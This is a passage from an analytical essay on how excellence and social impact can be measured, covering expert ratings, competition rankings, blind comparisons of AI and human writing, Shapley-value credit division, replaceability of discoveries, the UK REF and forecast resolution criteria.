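Judges rate works only against the others in the same pool, so a poem that gets a 5 among students' ten-minute efforts might get a 2 among prize-winning poems. Baer and McKool conclude that the technique can't provide standardised scores for comparisons between settings. If an AI system's stories averaged 4.2 in one study and novelists' stories averaged 3.8 in another, nobody could tell from these figures which stories were better.

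If researchers put both sets of stories into one pool, ranging from beginners to Nobel laureates, the difference between a good professional and a laureate might shrink to a fraction of a point, because judges have to spread their ratings over the full scale. A pool of only excellent work would let judges use more of the scale for that difference, but the ratings would be less reliable, as they are in any elite group.

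The technique also lacks qualified judges for the best work. Cseh and Jeffries quote a recommendation that judges should have clearly more expertise than the people whose work they rate. Published poets meet this standard when they judge students, but nobody meets it for the best living poet, or for an AI system that writes better than that poet. Most of the evidence for the technique concerns everyday creativity, and Baer and McKool acknowledge that experts agree most on such work.

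### A piano competition decided partly by lot

Judges at music competitions assess outstanding performers, and one competition's rules happen to reveal some of their errors. The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium is among the most demanding in the world. *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) describes its piano finals, in which twelve pianists play a new concerto that they have had one week to learn. Two perform each evening, in an order drawn by lot.

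Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used eleven of these competitions to test whether a high rank helps a pianist's career or only reflects talent that would have led to success anyway. The finalists' playing order was set by a draw, which has nothing to do with talent, but the 132 finalists from 1952 to 1991 were less likely to rank high if they played on the first evening or first on any evening. If pianists who ranked lower because of the draw also had worse careers, the rank itself must have made a difference.

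The calculation has two stages. The first predicts each pianist's rank from order of performance and gender, since women in the finals tended to rank lower. The second tests whether this predicted rank is related to later success. Ginsburgh and van Ours measured success by the pianist's presence in three record catalogues and by the combined ratings of twelve critics, on a scale from 0 to 48.

| Effect of ranking one place higher | Catalogues (0 to 3) | Critics' ratings (0 to 48) |
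|---|---|---|
| Using actual ranks | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Using ranks predicted from order and gender | 0.19 | 2.4 |

The effects in the second row are at least as large as those in the first, though they should be close to zero if talent alone explained why high-ranked pianists did well. The estimate for critics' ratings is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.0 to 3.7. The use of gender is a weakness because, if record companies or critics also favoured men, gender would affect careers directly and the second row would overstate the effect of rank.

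Ginsburgh suggests that the judges, who don't know the new concerto either, are stricter until they get used to it. He concludes that the finalists probably aren't ranked by talent, but the data show only that luck affects the ranking, and talent may affect it too. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) also found strong evidence of bias in the competition's piano and violin rankings from 1956 to 1999.

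Juries and audiences often prefer different performers. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law found that they chose the same winner in almost 40 per cent of 370 competitions between 1979 and 2021, but in only 27 per cent of piano competitions. With six finalists, they would agree 17 per cent of the time by chance.

### One set of songs, eight histories

A pianist's rank affects later success because other people act on it. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether people influence one another in the same way without a jury. They set up a website where 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

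Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The team measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in this independent group. Other participants also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The team randomly divided them among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The songs and the type of audience were the same in every world, so differences in a song's success between worlds had to come from chance and social influence. The songs appeared in random positions in the first experiment. In the second, they appeared in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more conspicuous.

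In both experiments, downloads were more unequally distributed in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Watts wrote in The New York Times that the song "Lockdown" came 26th of 48 in quality, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about a 50 per cent chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

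Quality still mattered, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters secretly reversed the popularity ranking. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with their false positions, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

Salganik and colleagues think that social influence is much stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and media attention. Their measure of quality was itself a kind of popularity, the average taste of one group of mostly young listeners when they chose alone. The experiment therefore shows how far success can depart from a group's own taste, but not how far that taste departs from the verdict of Hume's true judges.

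In the real world, each song or novel has only one history. Someone who saw only the world where "Lockdown" came first would naturally think it was the best song and could easily find reasons why. The same may be true of some famous novels.

### Prices, survival and familiarity

Retrospective measures of art are meant to avoid the influence of passing fashions by judging work long after it was made. The economist David Galenson used auction prices and how often textbooks illustrate a painting to work out when modern painters did their best work. By both measures, Picasso's best work came in his mid-twenties and Cézanne's at the end of his life. This agreement is encouraging, but the two measures are not quite independent, because collectors and textbook authors learn from the same art historians.

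Comparing prices within one painter's career, as Galenson did, avoids some of the problems of comparing different painters. But a painting's price depends on how many of the painter's works are for sale and how rich the keenest bidders are, and museums rarely sell the most famous paintings. Price also depends on who experts think painted the picture, so a new attribution can change the price of a painting that looks exactly as it did before. Artists made many copies of paintings by Pieter Brueghel the Younger, and in 2000 the expert Klaus Ertz published a catalogue to clarify which were his own. Ginsburgh, Radermecker and Tommasi (2019) used the catalogue to study how expert opinions affect prices, in *The effect of experts' opinion on prices of art works*.

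Hume's second test, survival, gives a way to check prizes. Ginsburgh compared the films that won the Oscar for best picture between 1950 and 1980 with three lists of the best films ever made, all from the late 1990s. Twenty of the 31 winners were on at least one list, which is impressive given that studios released thousands of films in those years. But in 18 of the 31 years, the winner wasn't the film that people later considered the year's best. In 1952 the Academy chose *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the lists, and didn't nominate *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three.

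Ginsburgh measured the survival of novels shortlisted for the Booker Prize by counting the editions published 11 to 20 years after the award. Only three of 14 winners had more editions than every other novel on their shortlist. Each shortlist had about five novels, so picking winners at random would have done about as well. Edition counts are a crude measure because they depend on readers' demand as well as merit, but they provide no evidence that the juries could identify the best novel on a good shortlist.

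Art that survives may also keep surviving partly because people are used to seeing it. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting reported that students tended to prefer the Impressionist paintings that appeared most often in library books. He then showed another class the less familiar paintings repeatedly, for a few seconds each and without comment. By the end of the course, those students no longer preferred the famous ones. People may therefore like famous paintings partly because they have seen them often, and publishers may keep reproducing them because people like them.

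Aaron Meskin and colleagues replied in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013). They repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American artist whose work sold very well but whom critics despised. The more often the students saw these paintings, the less they liked them. Their liking for paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais did not decline in this way. Familiarity alone is therefore not enough to make people like a picture, and repeated viewing may help them notice its faults.

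The two results are compatible. Cutting used only paintings by accomplished artists, and familiarity changed which ones students preferred. Meskin and colleagues deliberately chose an artist whom critics considered bad. It may be that people come to like a bad painting less as they get to know it, as Hume predicted, and that luck determines which of many good paintings becomes famous. If so, lasting fame is good evidence that a work is good, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a forgotten one.

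### Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

A blind test removes the effects of fame, because the judges don't know who made the work. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-experts to judge poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers tended to prefer the imitations. Porter and Machery suggested that this was because the AI's poems were simpler and easier to understand. Experts might well have judged differently, since students' ratings of poems matched those of published poets only weakly in the earlier experiment.

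Experts did prefer the human work in another experiment from that period, which *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises. Professional writers applied a set of creativity tests to short stories, and those by successful professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as those by language models.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and lay readers directly. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them current or former students on leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in writing. Each writer received a description of a passage by one of 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, along with 20 samples of that author's work. They were asked to write up to 450 words with the same content in the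 author's style. The researchers gave three language models the same instructions. They then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, excluding the passages to be imitated.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They divide the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI's excerpt with probability p, then

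odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Where the odds ratio was 8.16, readers chose the AI's excerpt 74 per cent of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as the other excerpt, not eight times as often. The table gives all the results as percentages.

| Readers | AI model | AI preferred for quality | AI preferred for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Instructions only | 27% | 29% |
| General readers | Instructions only | 57% | 51% |
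| MFA writers | Fine-tuned | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 70% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, the two groups of readers disagreed about which writing was better. Afterwards both preferred the AI's writing, though the experts' preference for its quality was modest (95 per cent confidence interval 52 to 63 per cent) and based on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports larger percentages for the same experiment, with a smaller group of 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases before the AI was fine-tuned, and the AI's writing in 62 per cent afterwards. These figures correspond to 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so they apparently count the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual votes.

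Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that lay readers mostly explained their choices by mentioning clarity, flow and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular uses of imagery and syntax. The experts also agreed with one another much more. For the quality of the excerpts before fine-tuning, Chakrabarty and colleagues give a kappa of 0.41 for the MFA writers and only 0.08 for the general readers. So although general readers leaned slightly towards the AI overall, they hardly agreed about which of its excerpts were good.

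Fine-tuning seems to have helped by removing the habits that experts disliked, such as clichés. An AI-writing detector flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts before fine-tuning and 3 per cent afterwards. After learning which excerpts were the AI's, many of the 21 writers interviewed said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that The New York Times later ran a blind quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. With so many readers, the lead can't be due to chance, but it is small, and a quiz can compare only a few passages.

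### Better than a professional, or equal to the best

These experiments differ in who did the human writing and who judged it.

| Experiment | Human writers | Judges | Preferred writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | Famous poets | Lay readers | AI |
| Creativity tests | Successful authors | Professional writers | Human |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, before fine-tuning | MFA writers | MFA writers | Human |
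| Chakrabarty and colleagues, after fine-tuning | MFA writers | MFA writers | AI |

The last row provides some support for "preferred to the median professional". The MFA writers were between 25 and 35 years old, most had published in respected magazines, and several have since signed contracts with major publishers. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that they are probably better than the average writer, which would make the result stronger. But they were writing short imitations of someone else for $75 each, which may not show how well they write in their own style.

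Testing whether AI writing is "equal to the best" requires outstanding writers and expert judges. Of the experiments here, only the one with the creativity tests comes close to having both, and the AI lost. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do much better. But the fine-tuned model's success doesn't show that it could match Han Kang, because nobody compared its excerpts with hers for quality.

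The result of that comparison depends on how far Han Kang is ahead of the MFA writers. The fine-tuned model beat them 58 per cent of the time, a lead of about 56 points on the Elo scale. If the same judges would prefer the famous authors' original passages to the MFA writers' imitations 75 per cent of the time, the Elo formula implies that the model would beat the originals only about 32 per cent of the time. If they would prefer the originals only 55 per cent of the time, the model would beat the originals about 53 per cent of the time. The experiment's results are consistent with both cases.

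Finding out would have taken little extra work, since the readers who judged style already had the original passages for reference. A fair test would need passages that neither the readers nor the model had seen, perhaps from books awaiting publication.

Even this would test only 450 words at a time. *Moby-Dick* has more than 200,000, and much of its reputation rests on its structure and themes, which a reader can't judge from a page. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend short excerpts by arguing that novelists write piece by piece and have to sustain voice and quality throughout a longer work. This reasonably supports using the test to measure prose. But the instructions also specified what should happen in each passage and whose style to use, and making those decisions is a large part of what makes a novelist exceptional.

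In visual art, Asher Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates AI as "superhuman (but requires human input)", so the rating applies to a person and a program together. It is also hard to tell how much credit AI deserves for prizewinning work. Jason Allen won a digital-art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture made using the image generator Midjourney, after writing and refining many prompts. The category was for emerging artists, so the competition was far from the top of the field. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, in 2024 with a novel in which, by her estimate, ChatGPT had written about 5 per cent of the text. Her prize recognises a much higher level of work, but it is very little evidence of what the AI could have written alone.

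Comparing one pair of texts at a time also hides repetition. If an AI model gave every story the same plot, each reader might see it only once and like it. *StoryScope* (2026) looked for such patterns in stories written from 10,272 prompts. Each prompt had one human story and five by different AI models, and each story was described by 304 narrative features. The five models' stories formed a tight cluster, well apart from the human ones. A classifier could still tell AI stories from human ones after the researchers edited the stories to remove differences in style.

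Differing from human stories doesn't make the AI stories worse, since the best human writers differ from most others. They also differ from one another, though, whereas the five models wrote similar kinds of story. Fine-tuning a model on one author's books makes its prose more distinctive, but the 450-word excerpts are too short to show whether fine-tuning also makes its plots more varied.

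## Estimating social impact

Few people would dispute that a vaccine does good when it prevents a child's death, whereas readers may never agree on whether Ovid is better than Horace. Deaths can also be counted, so it makes sense to say that one vaccine has prevented ten times as many as another. It is much harder to find out how many people would have died without the vaccine, and how much any one person contributed to preventing those deaths.

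### Choosing a unit

Estimating a person's social impact requires choosing an effect to measure, such as fewer deaths from measles, and a unit to measure it in. The simplest unit is lives saved, meaning deaths prevented over some period, but it counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 5 and leaves out illnesses that don't kill.

Healthy life-years measure both how long people live and how healthy they are. An analyst multiplies each year of life by a weight between 0 (as bad as death) and 1 (full health). A treatment that raises a patient's health weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years therefore adds two healthy life-years. The weights usually come from surveys in which people compare states of health, so they depend on opinion.

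Money-equivalent benefit is the most that people would pay for an improvement. It can cover faster trains and cheaper food as well as medicine. But rich people can pay more than poor people for the same relief from pain, so this unit gives more weight to benefits for the rich unless the analyst corrects for income.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose a drug prevents 30,000 deaths among people aged about 80, who each gain eight healthy years, and a vaccine prevents 20,000 deaths among children, who each gain 50. The drug saves more lives, but the vaccine adds 1 million healthy life-years and the drug only 240,000.

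### A vaccine that arrives five years early

Suppose two scientists develop a vaccine that prevents 10,000 deaths a year, and doctors use it for 30 years before something better replaces it. Each prevented death adds 50 healthy life-years. Without these two scientists, another team would have produced an equally good vaccine five years later. There is a 20 per cent chance that the fall in deaths came from cleaner water and the vaccine did nothing.

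| Estimate | Deaths prevented | Healthy life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit over 30 years | 300,000 | 15 million |
| Benefit of having the vaccine five years earlier | 50,000 | 2.5 million |
| One scientist's half of the credit | 25,000 | 1.25 million |
| The same, allowing for the 20 per cent chance of no effect | 20,000 | 1 million |

The second row is the pair's counterfactual impact. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, argues that this is the right measure of how much good someone does, because what matters is "not who does good but whether good is done". The last row is an expected value. One scientist's actual share is either 25,000 deaths or none, and 20,000 is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities.

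The first and last rows differ by a factor of 15, although they describe the same vaccine. Most of the difference comes from the five-year delay, which is also the hardest figure to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the two scientists had done something else. Every row below the first would be a fifth as large if the other team had been only one year behind, and six times as large if nobody else would have made a vaccine in those 30 years.

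### Dividing the credit

Both scientists were essential, so the vaccine would have come five years later if either had been missing. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of 50,000 deaths prevented. These add up to 100,000, twice as many as the two actually prevented. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the same problem with payments. If every member of a group is essential, each one's marginal contribution is the whole value the group creates, so the group can't pay everyone that much.

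The sum of counterfactual impacts can also be too small. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at roughly the same time. The counterfactual impact of each was zero, because the other would have invented calculus anyway.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always adds up to the total. To calculate it, one imagines the contributors joining a project one at a time, works out what each adds on joining, and averages this over every possible order. For two people, A and B,

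Shapley value of A = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here v(A) is what A would achieve alone, and v(A and B) is what the two achieve together. The table applies the formula to three versions of the vaccine project, with achievement measured in deaths prevented.

| Situation | A alone | B alone | Together | Counterfactual impact of A and B | Shapley value of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
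| Both are essential | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 and 50,000 | 25,000 and 25,000 |
| Either would be enough | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 and 0 | 25,000 and 25,000 |
| A could make a weaker vaccine alone | 20,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 and 30,000 | 35,000 and 15,000 |

The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, the three conditions listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total and that someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Symmetry means that interchangeable people get equal shares. Linearity means that a person's credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each.

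Sempere thinks people should also use the Shapley value to decide what to do. Suppose 20 people can either work on one project worth 100 units, for which all of them are essential, or each do a separate project worth 10. People who maximise their counterfactual impact will choose the joint project, because each can claim 100 units instead of 10. The world will then get 100 units instead of 200. Each person's Shapley value for the joint project is only 5, so people who maximise their Shapley value will work separately.

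But if 19 people are already committed to the joint project and won't change their minds, the twentieth should join them, because staying out would lose 100 units to gain 10. In that case, counterfactual impact leads to the right choice and the Shapley value doesn't. The Shapley value works better when the whole group can still choose together. It can also credit people who did nothing. In another of Sempere's examples, three equally good applicants apply to an organisation for one job that produces 100 units. The organisation gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two it doesn't hire.

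A person's Shapley value also depends on how one counts the other contributors. Sempere imagines a government that vaccinates 3 million people in an Indian state, and a charity that gets another 500,000 vaccinated by sending reminders. Both are necessary for the extra 500,000, so the charity gets credit for half of them, or 250,000. If the government is counted as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although nobody has done anything differently. Similarly, a scientist's share of a vaccine depends on whether the university, the funder and the technicians count as one contributor or as several hundred. No measurement can settle how to count them, so a figure for one person's share means little without a list of the other contributors.

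### How replaceable are great contributors?

The size of the delay depends on whether someone else would have made the same discovery, and how soon. Merton (1963) writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that there are thousands of recorded cases of scientists independently making similar discoveries. Such "multiples" suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem. The case of the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish is close to an experiment. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, summarising an earlier paper by Merton, reports that many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and that other scientists made them again.

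Merton argued that a scientific genius does the work of "a considerable array of other scientists", since others would eventually have made the same discoveries, but it would have taken many of them. Someone who makes 20 discoveries, each of which a different colleague would have made five years later, has brought all 20 forward by five years. That is a large counterfactual impact, even though none of the discoveries depended on that person.

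He also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed. If a funder supported only one team per problem to avoid duplication, some discoveries might not happen for a long time. Making the same discovery twice can also be useful, because scientists often overlook the first one. The zero in the counterfactual calculation for Newton and Leibniz assumes that one announcement would have been enough.

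Lists of famous multiple discoveries don't show how common such discoveries are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looks for evidence from whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had anticipated their current project, which implies a risk of being anticipated of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins.

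If h is the chance each year that someone else makes the discovery, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is

(1 − h)^t

The table applies this to the vaccine. The third column shows how many of the 30 years people would have gone without any vaccine, on average, if the two scientists had not made theirs.

| Chance per year that someone else makes it | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average years without it, out of 30 | Deaths prevented by the pair |
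|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 21.3 | 213,000 |
| 10% | 12% | 9.6 | 96,000 |
| 20% | 1% | 5.0 | 50,000 |

The top row uses a rate close to the one Clancy finds for ordinary papers, but a vaccine that could save 10,000 lives a year would attract far more competitors than an ordinary paper does. Clancy reports that the most studied cluster of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy suggests 10 per cent a year as an illustrative rate for important ideas, and concludes that plenty of other researchers could make the main discoveries in science if the first team did not, but that this is not true of the details.

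Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examined about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, it found more than one independent effort, counting failed attempts and written descriptions of a design that could plausibly have worked. For 72 of the 190 (38 per cent), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes the stronger claim that separate teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Potter's figure is more trustworthy as a rate, because he started from a general list of inventions rather than from known cases of multiple invention. But it probably understates how many of the inventions someone else would eventually have made, since most rivals stop trying once an invention exists.

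### The case for exceptions

The strongest candidates for irreplaceable work come from areas where few others were looking. Charles Goodyear worked alone for many years to develop vulcanised rubber. Thomas Hancock patented a similar process in England, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of never happening are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because they attract few competitors. Potter doubts that this is a serious risk, because more than one person independently made many of the inventions on his list, which includes some whose importance became clear only later. He concedes that his evidence is weak, since he didn't count inventions of this kind separately.

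Whole branches of a subject can also depend on a few people. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other. According to an account Clancy quotes, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields in Moscow that Americans studied much less. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years. After the isolation ended, he asked a Soviet colleague about it and found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

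People disagree about how soon others would have discovered relativity without Albert Einstein. He wrote that his special theory of relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905", since others had already worked out much of the mathematics. The general theory seems to have been further ahead of its time. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, an online discussion, argues that the two people who came closest to it, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were following Einstein's unfinished work. But another contributor lists general relativity among discoveries that several people made independently.

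It is hard to prove that a discovery was irreplaceable. If everyone accepts it at once, rivals have no reason to carry on, so nobody learns how close they were. Scientists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity for decades, until several of them made the same discovery again. A long delay like this shows that nobody else was close, but it also means the original discovery may have had little effect before others repeated it. The clearest evidence that a person was ahead of their time is therefore often evidence that their counterfactual impact was small.

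Even a short delay can matter if later discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. A contributor to the same discussion imagines scientists making one important discovery a year, in an order they can't change. Each discovery is worth $1 billion a year from then on. Making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year too, so the world is $1 billion better off every year from then on. This depends on scientists being ready to take the next step. If the next discovery also requires an instrument that nobody will build for another ten years, the head start is lost.

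Replaceability complicates comparisons between people and AI systems. Suppose an AI system designs the vaccine, and a rival company's system would have designed the same one three months later. The first system's counterfactual impact is 2,500 deaths prevented, a twentieth of the two scientists' impact with the same vaccine. The difference comes entirely from the strength of the competition, so counterfactual impact is a poor guide to which is more capable.

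### How little innovators earn

Income reflects some of an innovator's social impact, because customers pay for things that benefit them, but innovators keep only a small part of the benefit they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They initially kept about 7 per cent, and this share then shrank by about 20 per cent a year. The rest went mainly to consumers, through lower prices and better products. Nordhaus extended the analysis to major industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) and again concluded that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the value.

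Multiplying an innovator's income by 45 does not reliably estimate their impact, because 2.2 per cent is an average for a whole economy and the share each innovator keeps depends on how easily others can copy the work. An inventor who earns $10 million from a patented gadget and keeps 10 per cent of its value has created $100 million of benefit. One who earns $1 million from an idea that everyone copies, and keeps 0.1 per cent of its value, has created ten times as much benefit, or $1 billion. Someone who publishes a theorem may earn nothing from its use, and a company can make large profits from a product that harms people who never bought it.

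### Paying for past impact

In Britain, the Research Excellence Framework (REF) determines universities' core research funding for several years, based partly on the good that their research has already done. Impact outside academia counted for 20 per cent of the assessment in 2014 and 25 per cent in 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2021 increased impact weighting helps push scores*.

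Universities submit case studies of four or five pages. Each one summarises the research, explains what it changed and gives supporting evidence, according to *Do altmetrics assess societal impact in a comparable way to case studies?* (2018). It can cover the work of several researchers over up to 20 years. Panels of academics and people who use research then judge the impact's reach (how widely it spread) and significance (how much difference it made), and award up to four stars. In 2021, 900 academics and 220 research users assessed 6,781 case studies from 157 universities, according to REF's *Key facts* (2022). That is about one for every 11 researchers, so universities could choose their best examples.

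The average impact score was 3.35 out of 4, up from 3.24 in 2014 and higher than the 3.16 for research outputs. The rules had changed since 2014, which prevents a direct comparison, according to REF's *Overview report by Main Panel D and Sub-panels 25 to 34* (2022), so the rise doesn't show that British research became more useful. In medicine and the life sciences, universities entered many more staff than in 2014 but submitted fewer case studies, as REF's *Overview report by Main Panel A and Sub-panels 1 to 6* (2022) notes, so they could be more selective about which ones to submit.

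Scores this high also make it hard to distinguish exceptional impact from high impact. According to the University of Reading's *REF 2021*, 44 per cent of the university's case studies received the highest grade. Research that saved a million lives could score no higher, even though social benefits can differ by a factor of thousands. The REF can show that a department has done a lot of good, but not that one of its researchers has done an exceptional amount.

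The two criteria also concern total benefit, so assessors who follow them don't have to estimate whether someone else's research would soon have had the same effect, or how much of the credit belongs to people outside the university. If two universities both did essential work on a vaccine, the same lives saved could raise both their scores. Demonstrating impact for the 2014 exercise also cost universities an estimated £55 million, out of a total cost of about £246 million.

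It is hard to tell how well the assessors agree, because REF (2022) publishes the share of each department's impact submission that received each grade, but not the marks individual assessors gave. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (Kousha, 2024) provides an indirect check. ChatGPT scored 6,220 of the 2021 case studies, and its scores correlated with the departments' average scores in all 34 subject areas, with correlations ranging from 0.18 in economics to 0.56 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience.

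Since reliability limits correlation, the departmental averages must have a reliability of at least 0.56², or about 0.31, in psychology. In economics the minimum is 0.03, which is compatible with almost any level of agreement. Even the psychology figure may partly reflect a bias that ChatGPT shares with the assessors. ChatGPT matched the panels best when it saw only the title and summary of each case study, perhaps because the summaries contain what matters most, or because ChatGPT and the assessors both responded to how impressive the claims sounded.

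The impact scores have some connection with other measures of research. UKRI's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 impact case studies* found that, in medicine and the life sciences, 9.7 per cent of the papers behind the case studies were among the world's most cited 1 per cent. Since universities chose which research to submit, this doesn't show that highly cited research is generally more useful to society.

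A funder that pays for past impact doesn't have to predict which research will succeed. It still has to divide the credit and estimate what would have happened without each contributor, because if it paid every essential contributor for the whole benefit, it would pay for that benefit several times. The money also arrives years after the work, and under the REF, it goes to the university instead of the people who did the research.

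### Moral disagreement and partial rankings

Even perfect data about what each person caused would not put all benefactors on a single scale, because people disagree about what is worth more. Suppose one person's work saves 20,000 lives today and another's will save 100,000 lives in 200 years. Someone who counts all lives equally will rank the second person far higher. Someone who accepts the same facts but gives future lives 1 per cent less weight for each year of delay will count the 100,000 lives as about 13,400 and rank the first person higher.

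Lives and liberties raise the same problem. The table describes three imaginary benefactors. A year of liberty here means one year of freedom for a person who would otherwise have been in prison for their beliefs.

| Benefactor | Healthy life-years added | Years of liberty added |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million | 0 |
| Q | 500,000 | 10 million |
| R | 400,000 | 6 million |

If a year of liberty is worth w healthy life-years, Q has done more good than P when w is above 0.05, and R has done more than P when w is above 0.1. A doctor and a civil-rights lawyer might choose different values of w, and statistics on health or imprisonment could not show which was right. Some people would refuse to choose any value, because they think no number of extra life-years can make up for a loss of liberty.

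Q has still done more good than R on all of these views, because Q added more of both. Limited agreement about w can settle other comparisons too. If everyone accepts that w is between 0.2 and 1, Q ranks first, then R, then P. A range of 0.01 to 1 is too wide to rank P against the other two.

A ranking is also reliable when the benefits are of the same kind and the estimates differ greatly. Suppose that estimates of lives saved may be up to ten times too high or too low. Someone with an estimate of 1 million has then saved at least 100,000 people, and someone with an estimate of 1,000 has saved at most 10,000, so the first person certainly saved more. But two people with estimates of 1 million and 500,000 could be in either order. Most comparisons between leading benefactors are probably this close, or involve benefits as different as P's and Q's.

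## Forecast questions and what counts as reaching the level

People who can't tell which of two leading benefactors did more good also can't tell when an AI system has overtaken them both. To write a question with a definite answer, a forecaster has to replace "as good as the best" with an event that people can check. The resolution criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether the event has happened, should specify the task, the comparison group, how much human help the AI may have, who judges the result and when the question closes.

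The forecast "AI will write as well as the best novelists by 2030" is hard to check because it specifies little more than a date. "A novel by an AI will reach the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list by the end of 2030" is much easier to check, once someone has decided how much of the text the AI must have written. But it describes a different event, which could happen years before or after an AI equals the best novelists.

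### What substitutes add and lose

| Substitute for "as good as the best" | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A bestseller | Marketing, fame, and readers' curiosity about AI or dislike of it | Literary quality |
| A major prize | One jury's taste, luck, and rules about who may enter | Comparison with anything outside that year's entries |
| A publishable theorem | A journal's delays and its view of what is important | The distance between an ordinary professional and the best |
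| Parity in a blind test | Dependence on which people write and which people judge | Long works, and the choice of what to write |

The same substitute can be too easy or too hard to meet. For example, a publisher with a large advertising budget might turn a mediocre AI novel into a bestseller, while bookshops might refuse to stock a masterpiece because an AI wrote it. A theorem has the advantage that a computer can check its proof, but thousands of mathematicians publish theorems every year, so publishing one doesn't place an AI among the best.

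A finding of parity in a blind test also depends on the number of comparisons. If readers choose the AI's work in 50 cases out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. The human writers could still have a real lead of 70 Elo points, equivalent to winning 60 per cent of comparisons. A criterion of "no significant difference" is therefore easier to meet in a small test than in a large one.

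Suppose p is the chance that AI reaches the real target by the closing date. If it does, the substitute event happens with probability a, and if it doesn't, with probability b. Then

chance of the substitute event = p × a + (1 − p) × b

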